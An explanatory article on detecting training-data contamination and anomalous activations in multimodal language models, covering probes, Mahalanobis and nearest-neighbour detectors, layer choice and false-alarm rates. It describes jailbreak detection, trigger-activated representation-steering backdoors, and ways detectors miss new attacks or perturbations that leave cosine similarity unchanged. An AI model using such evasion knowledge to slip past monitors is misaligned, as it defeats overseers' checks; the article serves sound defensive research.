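# Detecting data contamination and anomalous internal states in multimodal language models from their representations

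## What is being detected, and where inside the model?

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text, so it can answer a typed question about a photograph. To produce an answer, it computes millions of numbers called activations. Researchers have built statistical tests on these activations to detect two things. The first is data contamination, which means that the model's training data included questions from a test, or close variants of them, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. The second is anomalous internal states, which are unusual activations that can indicate a malicious input or a model that somebody has tampered with. Most of the evidence on both comes from small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and nobody knows how much of it applies to the much larger commercial models.

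### One photograph, one question

LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, can take a street photograph and the question "What colour is the traffic light?" as input. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the LLaVA-1.5 design, which many later experiments use. It consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making vision-language models faster, reports that most current ones have the same structure.

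The model processes the image first. The software resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes the encoder's 24 × 24 grid, which divides the image into 576 square patches. The encoder, CLIP, is a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It turns each patch into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The encoder can use information from every other patch when it computes a patch's vector, so the vector for a patch of sky may already carry some information about the street below it.

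The projector, a small two-layer network, then converts each of the 576 vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors. The resulting visual tokens occupy positions in the sequence as words do, but they don't correspond to words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that decoding them through the model's vocabulary at this point yields nothing meaningful.

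Meanwhile the model splits the question into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. It places these after the visual tokens and passes the whole sequence through the language model, a transformer, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, against 24 in the encoder, by the count in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). A layer does two things. Its attention step moves information between positions in the sequence, and its feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to what was there before:

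$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the attention step, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward step. From here on, "activation" and "hidden state" both mean $h_i^{l}$.

The vector at each position is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They studied text-only toy models of at most two layers, but this addition is part of the architecture and also happens in LLaVA. One could rotate the whole activation space, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, so no single coordinate has to mean anything by itself. It therefore makes more sense for a detector to use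 directions and distances in the space than individual coordinates.

Each position in the language model attends only to itself and earlier positions. Since the image comes before the question, the vectors at the image positions cannot depend on the question, as *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out. The street photograph produces the same activations at its 576 positions whether the user then asks about the traffic light or about something dangerous. A detector that reads only those positions will therefore miss any attack that depends on combining an innocent picture with a text, so it has to read the text positions as well.

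The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the final layer's vector at the last position, which combines information from the whole input. Neo and colleagues traced how information about an object in the image reaches that position. They replaced the visual tokens that covered an object and its immediate surroundings, on average about 33 of the 576, with an average token. LLaVA-1.5 then left the object out of its description in 72% of the cases where it had named it before. When they instead erased the few visual tokens with unusually large vectors, which some researchers think hold a summary of the whole image, the model omitted the object in only 5% of such cases. They also blocked attention between chosen positions and found that the model moves the object information to the last position in its middle and late layers.

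Other models process images differently. Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches down to 256 visual tokens, and its 4-billion-parameter version has 34 layers, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one token. It also uses a technique called DeepStack, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which adds features from three depths of the encoder to the activations of the language model's first three layers. Some visual information therefore enters Qwen3-VL after the input layer, whereas all of it enters LLaVA at the input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts three independent versions of the technique in the nine models it examines. Layer 3 therefore doesn't play the same role in every model, and a detector tuned to a layer of one model may need retuning for another.

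### One vector per input

A single image-and-question pair leaves several hundred vectors at every layer, and most detectors need one. The step that gets from many to one is called pooling, and two versions dominate. Last-token pooling keeps only the vector at the final position, $h_T^{l}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Mean pooling averages over all positions:

$$\bar h^{l} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i^{l}$$

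The reason to use the last token's representation is that this token comes after all the others, so it can hold a summary of the whole input. The mean weights all tokens equally, which dilutes any signal that only a few of them carry, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) observes.

This dilution is severe with images. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) collected activations from a LLaVA-type model on pairs of images and short questions. Image tokens made up 28.4 million of the 31.6 million tokens, or about 90%, so the question contributes little to an average over all of them. Even an object in the picture barely affects the average if it occupies only 33 of the image's 576 tokens. Averaging the text and image positions separately stops the image from diluting the question, but the rest of the image still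 dilutes the object.

It is not settled which pooling method works better, and the comparisons cited here all use text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* got its best result from the last token on one of three tasks, and from max pooling, which keeps the largest value at any position, on the other two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than the last token every time. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found little difference between mean and max pooling and called the last token unstable. *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19 pooling strategies. It seems safest to treat the choice as a setting tuned on particular data, and to be suspicious when a detector outperforms another that used different pooling.

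Examining a model's activations can reveal information that never reaches its answer. Veikherman and colleagues studied errors such as calling a red traffic light green. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to tell whether the evidence for the right answer was present inside the model. They estimate that it was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because a probe can rely on an accidental cue, they also derived cautious lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the evidence becomes easier or harder to see. These results concern colours, materials and shapes, so traces of training exposure or of an attack may not be as easy to find.

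### Two definitions of contamination

Contamination concerns how a model was trained. People usually judge it for a whole test set because they want to know whether they can trust a score. They use two definitions, which don't always lead to the same conclusion.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as any leakage of evaluation data into the training data. For a multimodal model, the leak may involve a question's text alone or the text with its image. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect on performance, counting a model as contaminated if its benchmark score is inflated in a way that does not generalise to comparable questions.

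Their test compares a model's score on the original benchmark with the score predicted from a similar reference benchmark. To make that prediction, they run a set of other models on both benchmarks and see how a score on one normally translates into a score on the other. In their worked illustration, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark. An ordinary model with that score would get 37% on the original, but this one gets 72%. The estimated contamination is the 35-point difference.

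Exposure can occur without inflation. The developers of GPT-3 and PaLM found test questions in their training data, split the tests into overlapping and clean parts, and saw mostly small differences in score, as Ravaut and colleagues report. These models were contaminated under the first definition, exposure, but on this evidence hardly at all under the second, inflation. The evidence is not very strong, because the developers looked for shared runs of words and could have counted reworded questions as clean. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which altered test items raised scores almost as much as exact ones. Inflation can also occur without exposure. A developer who trains fifty versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a benchmark has inflated its score there, even if no test question entered the training data.

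Estimates of how much contamination inflates a model's score depend on the baseline. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, added to its training data. Accuracy on those questions rose from 61.4% to about 70%. When they shuffled the order of the answer options, the contaminated models lost only two to three points. Most of the gain remained, so anyone using the shuffled test as the baseline would have measured only about a third of the real inflation.

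Membership inference is the same problem for a single example. The task is to decide, from a model's behaviour or activations, whether that example was in the training data. Examples in the training data are called members, and the rest non-members. Membership inference tests only for exposure, and a verdict on one example is unreliable. When Song and colleagues shuffled the ScienceQA answer options for the ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B, 10.5% of the test questions went from right to wrong, although overall accuracy rose slightly. Such a change might mean that the model had memorised the original order, or that it had been guessing. Over a thousand questions, the effects of guessing tend to cancel out, which is another reason to judge whole test sets.

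### What makes a state anomalous

An internal state is anomalous when the activations a model produces for an input are unusual compared with those for a reference set of inputs chosen as normal. For example, if the reference set is a thousand holiday photographs with questions in English, a scanned Japanese invoice will probably produce activations far from all of theirs, even though it is harmless. Adding a few hundred invoices to the reference set would make the same activations normal. An attack that looks like an ordinary question about an ordinary photograph, meanwhile, may produce activations within the normal range. Each experiment therefore has to test how closely unusual activations correspond to harmful inputs for its own reference set.

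Exposure, meaning whether a question was in the training data, is fixed once training ends and doesn't depend on what the question is compared with. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that a chosen trigger sets off. Like exposure, it dates from training, but it may become visible only when the trigger appears.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors output a score, and a user picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. For example, a membership detector might give four members the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five non-members the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.55, it flags three of the four members, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five non-members, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but leaves only two members flagged.

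AUC, the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Here the member scores higher in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The best probes of Veikherman and colleagues reached 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

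A detector with a high AUC can still be useless as an alarm. If 10 of 10,000 daily inputs are attacks, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 9 attacks but raises about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are wrong. This is why careful papers also report the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate, often 1%, where random guessing would give a true positive rate of 1%.

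Dekoninck and colleagues note that most of the earlier contamination detectors they tested need a separate threshold for each model and benchmark, and that setting a threshold requires examples the investigator knows are clean. They supplied such examples for their comparison but called this unrealistic. AUC needs no threshold, so a paper that reports only AUC does not show this problem.

### Who can run which test

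| What the investigator has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Answers only ("black box") | Comparing scores on original, altered and parallel questions |
| Answers and token probabilities ("grey box") | Checking whether the model finds a test item suspiciously predictable |
| The weights ("white box") | Running the model and recording activations at any layer |
| The training data | Searching it for test items |

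The first three levels follow Ravaut and colleagues, who treat access to the training data as a separate matter. Searching that data is the most direct way to establish exposure, although a word-for-word search misses paraphrases. Other tests need only the model's answers. Song and colleagues applied their shuffling test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which has public weights. *ConStat*, which also needs only answers, was tested on small models that its developers had deliberately contaminated. It detected 98% of those whose gains did not extend to new questions of the same kind, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. Some of those models had trained only on reworded questions, which makes contamination harder to detect for methods that look for the originals. A detector that reads activations has to offer more than these tests do to justify the extra access.

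Only the provider has access to a closed model's activations. The model computes them on the provider's servers, and users receive only text, sometimes with token probabilities, which isn't enough to reconstruct the activations. The provider's staff could run every test in the table, but outside researchers who want activations have to work with open-weight models.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't make its training data public, either. Anyone can record the activations of Qwen3-VL, but according to its technical report, the training data includes 30 million images of text collected in-house and 4 million internal documents, which outsiders cannot search. They can compute a membership score for a test question but cannot check whether it is right. The usual solution is to train a model with known test items planted in the data, as Song and colleagues did. This is affordable at 7 billion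 parameters, but most laboratories could not do it at the scale of a leading commercial model.

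## How is an activation given an anomaly score?

Once an investigator has one vector for each input, a detector converts each vector into a score. Detectors differ in the examples they need beforehand and in what they assume about how activations are distributed. Investigators use the same formulas to detect attacks, tampering and training exposure, but label the examples differently.

### Linear probes

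A linear probe needs labelled examples of both kinds, for instance ordinary prompts and attacks, or non-members and members. Its score is

$$s(h) = w^\top h + b$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until bad examples mostly score above zero and normal ones below. Logistic regression, a common way to do this, also converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

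The probe puts a flat boundary through the activation space and measures how far an input lies to one side of it. This works if a single direction separates the two kinds of input and if the training examples resemble later inputs, which they often don't. If every attack in the training set includes an image and every normal example is plain text, the probe can separate them perfectly by detecting images.

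When there are few training examples, a perfect score on them is not evidence that a probe has learned a real pattern. A probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can almost always separate up to 4,097 examples, even if the labels are random. It therefore has to be tested on examples that played no part in its training.

### Distance in units of spread

Investigators may have no examples of the attack that worries them. A one-class detector needs only normal examples and flags whatever lies far from them. Straight-line distance from the average is the obvious score, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

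$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the normal examples and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

Suppose a normal cluster in two dimensions has mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, and no correlation. The point (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$, and the point (0, 1.5) has a distance of $\sqrt{2.25/0.25} = 3$. The second point is half as far from the centre in ordinary distance but twice as anomalous by this measure, because normal points vary much less vertically than horizontally. If the cluster is Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), about 32% of normal points lie beyond a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5, but only 1.1% lie beyond 3.

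*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) derives the same distance through whitening, which is easier to picture. Whitening rotates the cluster so that its long and short axes line up with the coordinate axes, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The cluster becomes a ball, and the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance from its centre.

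This assumes that the normal examples form one roughly elliptical cloud. If text-only inputs cluster around −10 on some axis and inputs with images cluster around +10, the mean is 0, and an input at 0 is scored as perfectly normal even though it lies in the empty space between the groups. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* by fitting a separate Gaussian to each dataset and taking the distance to the nearest one. They study jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model past its safety training.

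Distances also grow with the number of dimensions, so a threshold that works in two dimensions won't work in thousands. For normal Gaussian data, the squared distance from the mean averages $d$, the number of dimensions, so an ordinary input in 4,096 dimensions lies about 64 from the mean.

### Too many dimensions, too few examples

The covariance matrix for a 4,096-dimensional activation has about 8.4 million distinct entries. In one trial, Hua and colleagues had 414 harmless examples to estimate it from. Once the mean is subtracted, 414 points can vary in at most 413 directions, so the measured variance in the other 3,683 directions is exactly zero. The Mahalanobis formula divides by variance, so the distance is undefined without some correction. Slightly more than 4,096 examples would make the division possible, but the smallest estimated variances would still be much too small, which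 would inflate the distances.

The usual correction is shrinkage, which mixes the measured covariance $S$ with a round ball of the same average variance:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

The term $\mathrm{tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Any $\lambda$ above zero makes every variance positive. Hua and colleagues use the Ledoit-Wolf method, which uses the data to estimate the $\lambda$ that minimises the expected error.

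Shrinkage stabilises the anomaly scores but also changes them. In the two-dimensional example, the average variance is 2.125. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the variances become 3.625 and 0.625, and the two points have distances of 1.58 and 1.90, compared with 1.5 and 3 without shrinkage. Above $\lambda = 0.32$, the order reverses and (3, 0) becomes the more anomalous point. At $\lambda = 1$, the score is ordinary distance on a different scale.

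The value of $\lambda$ is therefore worth reporting. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated a covariance for only six features from 150 rows of data, and in one setting Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage still gave $\lambda = 0.79$. A value near 1 means that the data contained no usable evidence of correlations, so a "Mahalanobis" detector with such a value makes almost no use of correlations between features.

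Other corrections require less computation. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a small constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) ignores the correlations and divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation, which requires 4,096 estimates instead of 8.4 million. But unlike the full Mahalanobis distance, the resulting distance depends on the coordinate axes, which may not correspond to anything meaningful.

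Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the examples vary most and keeps the top $k$. In the two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis accounts for 94% of the variance, so PCA with $k=1$ keeps that axis and discards the vertical one. The point (3, 0) still has a distance of 1.5, but the real anomaly, (0, 1.5), now has a distance of 0.

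Real data can behave in a similar way. On medical images, *MaRS* (2026) found over 90% of the normal variance in fewer than a third of the directions. Relative to normal images, unfamiliar ones deviated 1.64 times more strongly in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints*, which studies text models, also reports that its clearest anomalies appear where normal inputs vary little.

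PCA still often helps, because the variance of those low-variance directions is the hardest to estimate. Hua and colleagues tried PCA with a Mahalanobis detector that also uses known attacks. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, keeping 256 components raised accuracy from 79.1% to 87.7%. On InternVL3-8B, the AUC was 0.81 without reduction, 0.89 with 128 components and 0.83 with 256. These results don't suggest a clear rule for how many components to keep, and Hua and colleagues got better results by training a small network to do the reduction. Some detectors, such as *TrajGuard* (2026), apply shrinkage after PCA.

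### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids the covariance matrix. It stores the normal examples and scores a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them:

$$r_k(h) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

The method makes no assumption about the shape of the normal set, which may be curved or fall into several clusters. With enough examples, it also accounts for differences in spread automatically. In the two-dimensional cluster, normal points are about 29 times denser around (3, 0) than around (0, 1.5), so the second point is farther from its nearest neighbours and the detector correctly ranks it as more anomalous.

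This method assumes that the stored examples cover the normal range densely and that distance is a good measure of similarity. Both assumptions hold less well in 4,096 dimensions, where the nearest and farthest examples tend to be at similar distances. A small $k$ makes the score depend on a few stray examples, while a large $k$ blurs small clusters. Hua and colleagues used $k=3$ with 414 examples. With a larger set they used $k=50$ and found that larger values made little difference. They first scaled every vector to length 1, so that only its direction counted.

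If the stored examples include attacks, the detector can take a vote. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, score an input at each layer by the fraction of its $k$ nearest neighbours that are malicious:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(h)} \mathbf{1}[y_i = \text{malicious}]$$

$N_k(h)$ is the set of neighbours and $y_i$ is the label of neighbour $i$. With $k=5$ the score can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, but averaging over a range of layers allows values in between. The score also depends on how many examples of each kind are stored. Azov and colleagues stored about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, so an input with effectively random neighbours would score about 0.31, and the score should not be read as a probability of attack.

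### Unfamiliar inputs and malicious ones

A one-class detector measures only how unfamiliar an input is, so it can flag harmless inputs, such as the scanned invoice described earlier. If its threshold is 5, it flags a chest X-ray at distance 8 from the normal set, even though the X-ray is at distance 12 from every known attack.

Hua and colleagues found this failure in JailDAM, an earlier one-class detector. JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, on harmless examples only, and treats a large rebuilding error as a sign of attack. It works on vectors from a separate CLIP model, not on the activations of the model it protects. Its AUC was 0.91 on a test of attacks and familiar kinds of harmless images, but fell to 0.71 when Hua and colleagues added harmless radiology questions and plain text instructions. The average error was slightly higher for the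 radiology questions (0.166) than for the attacks (0.158), and was 0.099 for the familiar harmless inputs. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, fell from 0.95 to 0.57, though some of that drop was inevitable because the second test contained more harmless inputs. The AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of harmless inputs, so its fall is better evidence.

A contrastive score uses known attacks as a second reference set:

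$$s(h) = D_{\text{normal}}(h) - D_{\text{bad}}(h)$$

The X-ray's score is 8 − 12 = −4. The score is negative because the X-ray is closer to the normal examples than to the attacks, so the detector lets it through. The same subtraction works with nearest-neighbour distances.

There is a statistical argument for comparing two sets. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing an activation if the input is bad, divided by its probability if the input is normal. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate catches more bad inputs than a threshold on this ratio. If both sets are Gaussian, its logarithm is

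$$\log\frac{p(h\mid\text{bad})}{p(h\mid\text{normal})} = \tfrac12\left(D_{\text{normal}}^2 - D_{\text{bad}}^2\right) + \tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_{\text{normal}}|}{|\Sigma_{\text{bad}}|}$$

where $|\Sigma|$, the determinant, measures the volume of each cloud. A one-class detector can estimate only the normal half of this. When the two covariances are equal, the formula simplifies to a linear probe with $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{normal}})$, so a probe and a Mahalanobis detector can be the same thing.

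The contrastive score doesn't always rank inputs in the same order as the log-likelihood ratio, although Hua and colleagues describe the two as monotonically related. They can differ because the ratio uses squared distances and the score uses unsquared ones. For example, suppose the clouds have equal volume and a second input lies at distance 1 from the normal set and 6 from the attacks. The X-ray looks more suspicious than this input by contrastive score (−4 against −5), but less suspicious by log ratio (−40 against −17.5). The two measures still agree on which set is closer, and they would rarely disagree near zero, but the optimality proof applies to the ratio and only approximately to the score.

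The bigger weakness is that a new kind of attack may also be far from every known attack. A real attack at distances 8 and 12 would get the same score as the X-ray, −4, and go undetected. Hua and colleagues tested their detector on conversations that gradually become malicious. It classified only 11.2% of them correctly when its training examples included no such conversations, but adding five to ten greatly improved its accuracy.

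*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for text prompts, reports unfamiliarity as a separate result. It measures an input's distance to the safe examples and to the unsafe ones. If the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, it labels the input as unlike anything in its training data. With a threshold of 5, the X-ray and the new attack would both get this label, since the smaller distance is 8. The label doesn't show whether either is malicious, but a system could send such inputs to a person or a slower check.

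### Comparing one layer with the next

All these scores treat an activation as a point in space. A detector can also look at how the activation changes on its way through the model. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, use this to look for models whose code someone has altered so that a trigger adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. They describe each input by the cosine similarity between successive layers:

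$$\psi = \left[\cos(h^0, h^1),\ \cos(h^1, h^2),\ \dots,\ \cos(h^{L-1}, h^L)\right]$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each layer normally changes the activation only modestly, so activations at neighbouring layers point in similar directions, and a sudden turn suggests interference. Qwen3-VL has 36 transitions between layers, and computing three cosines for each (for all tokens together, for the average token and for the last token) gives 108 numbers. These are far easier to model than thousands of coordinates at every layer.

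They pass these numbers to an isolation forest, a one-class detector made of many random decision trees. Each tree picks a feature at random, splits the examples at a random value, and repeats until every example is alone. Unusual examples end up alone after few splits. The standard score is

$$a(\psi) = 2^{-\bar m(\psi)/c(n)}$$

where $\bar m(\psi)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate the input and $c(n)$ is the average for a tree built from $n$ examples. It approaches 1 for clear anomalies and equals 0.5 for an average input. Briglia and colleagues use the opposite direction, with lower scores more anomalous, so one can't compare their thresholds with those of other papers without checking the sign.

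Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can miss a change that mostly lengthens an activation. Suppose an activation is (10, 0) and a layer normally adds (1, 1), so the cosine between the activations before and after the layer is 0.996. If an attacker also adds (0, 5), the cosine falls to 0.878, which makes the interference obvious. If the attacker instead adds (5, 0), which is the same size but points in the direction of the original activation, the cosine rises to 0.998. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* subtracts successive activations, which would reveal both changes.

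### Choosing a layer

Most detectors read one layer or a few, and someone has to choose them. Hua and colleagues ran 100 pairs of nearly identical prompts through each model. In one pair, the user asks how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site or how to snipe a person there. Because the wording is so similar, a layer that separates the pairs is probably responding to the harmful meaning. They measured the separation in three ways:

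- **Margin.** They fit the flat boundary that leaves the widest empty strip between the two classes. The strip's width is $2/\lVert w \rVert$. Doubling every activation doubles the margin, so it is comparable between layers only if the vectors are on the same scale.
- **Silhouette score.** For each prompt, $a$ is the average distance to its own class and $b$ is the average distance to the other. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. With $a=2$ and $b=5$ it is 0.6, and a negative value means that the prompt is closer to the wrong class.
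- **Distance ratio.** This divides the distance between the two class means by the average spread within the classes. Means 6 apart with spreads of 2 and 4 give 6/3 = 2.

They put the measures on a common scale and averaged them for each layer. The average was highest at layers 14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it had a correlation above 0.8 with the later performance of detectors at each layer. With other sets of prompts, the top layers for LLaVA fell between 14 and 20, so the method identifies a range of good layers more reliably than a single best one.

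The paired prompts are text, but the best layers for images may differ. Azov and colleagues tuned the layer range separately for text and images. In the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, the best range was the first half of the model for text and the second half for images. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* found that signs of a backdoor appear in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2, so it monitors every layer.

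The choice of token also has a large effect, and there is some evidence of this from images. At layer 16 of LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version of the contrastive detector had an AUC of 0.99 with the last token and 0.74 with the mean of all tokens. Azov and colleagues also got better results from the last token in three of the four combinations of model and input type they compared. The exception was images in Gemma-3.

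Reporting only the best layer inflates the result if the layer was chosen on the same test data. If 32 layers all have a true AUC of 0.80, and each is measured with an independent random error of about 0.03, the highest measurement will be about 0.86 on average. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to be similar, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids the problem. *TrajGuard* does this with attacks that share no prompts or templates with its test set.

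Reporting only the best of several training runs can also make a detector look more accurate than it is on average. Hua and colleagues trained each detector 20 times from different random starting points. At layer 15 of LLaVA, their nearest-neighbour version had an average false positive rate of 16.5%, while the best run had 0.7%. They report both, and the average is the rate to expect from a new run.

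### From scores to alarms

When attacks are rare, as in the earlier example, most alarms can be false, and the false positive rate largely decides how many. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false positive rate of 1% raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so 8.7% of its alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 49% are. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is malicious, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

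$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

A detector with 8.7% precision may still be useful. It narrows a million prompts to about 11,000 that contain nearly all the attacks, and a slower, more accurate detector could then check those.

This problem tends to be easy to miss in published tests because attacks make up a far larger share of their inputs than of real traffic. Half the inputs in the main test by Hua and colleagues are malicious. At layer 15, their nearest-neighbour detector caught 95.3% of attacks on average, with the 16.5% false positive rate given above, so about 85% of its alarms on that test were real. On the million prompts, it would raise about 165,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

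They respond that an operator can set a stricter threshold, and that an AUC near 0.99 indicates the detector would still catch most attacks. An operator can do that, but the AUC doesn't guarantee that the detector would still catch most attacks. Suppose 1.4% of harmless inputs score higher than every attack and the rest score lower than every attack. The AUC is then 0.986, the same as their best average result, yet at a false positive rate of 1% the detector catches no attacks. Real score distributions are unlikely to be that extreme, but only measuring the true positive rate at the strict threshold can rule it out.

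A method can also rank inputs well but use a bad threshold. When Hua and colleagues ran the Mahalanobis version on InternVL3-8B without reducing the dimensions, the scores were informative, with an AUC of 0.81, but accuracy was 50.6%, no better than chance.

The safest way to set a threshold is to use many clean examples that were not used to fit the detector. If 500 such examples produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean examples with no false alarms.

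A threshold set on a large clean dataset can still produce more false alarms than intended when later inputs differ from that data. Azov and colleagues set thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, using more than 15,000 harmless validation examples across text and images. On new test data, the rate was 6% for text in Gemma-3 and 11% for images in Phi-3.5-vision. Tuning more settings for each model did not prevent this. The Phi-3.5-vision detector with the 11% rate had its layers, number of neighbours and PCA setting tuned for that model, whereas a version that shared settings across models and tuned only the threshold produced no false alarms on the same images.

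## Why is contamination harder to detect in image-text data?

A multimodal model can train on a test question's text, its image or both, and at different stages, while a text-only model can train only on the text. Researchers designed most contamination tests for text, and several of them stop working when part of the question is a picture.

### Two ways for a question to leak

Suppose a benchmark shows a photograph of a road sign and asks "What is the speed limit on this road?" The options are 25, 35 and 45, and the sign reads 35. Developers usually train a language model on text first, then connect it to a vision encoder and train it on images paired with text. Song and colleagues, who developed the detection framework MM-Detect, define two kinds of contamination based on the stage at which the leak occurs. Contamination is unimodal if the text-only training data contained the question,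 and cross-modal if the image-text training data contained the question together with its image. Both definitions apply whether or not the data also contained the answer.

A leak can raise a model's benchmark score whether or not it includes the image. If a web page listed the benchmark's questions and answers, the language model could have learned to answer the question about the sign with "35" before it processed any images. It would then answer correctly without using the photograph. If the leak also included the photograph, the model could have learned to link that photograph with "35" and still be bad at reading other signs.

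These definitions don't cover the common case where an image appeared in training with different text. COCO, a collection of photographs from the website Flickr, supplies images to several training datasets, each with its own questions. A model trained on one of these datasets may have processed a benchmark's photograph many times without ever processing the benchmark's question about it. A membership test for images could correctly classify that photograph as training data even though the benchmark had not leaked.

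### Why methods for text break

The most direct method for text is to search the training data for the test question. Searching for an image is harder, because copies of the same photograph can differ in size, cropping and compression. Developers also deliberately alter images and questions to create more training examples. Song and colleagues considered counting the overlapping examples impractical, so they read the models' technical reports to see which datasets the developers had used.

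A second family of methods checks whether a model finds a test item suspiciously predictable. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. Song and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes all such text predictable, so members are hard to distinguish from non-members. LLaVA-1.5-13B had a perplexity of 1.45 on ScienceQA's training questions and 1.44 on MMStar, a newer benchmark.

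This formula can't be applied to the image. Each text token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, so one can look up the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Visual tokens don't correspond to any vocabulary entry. The model still computes a probability for every vocabulary entry at each image position, but none of those entries is the correct next token.

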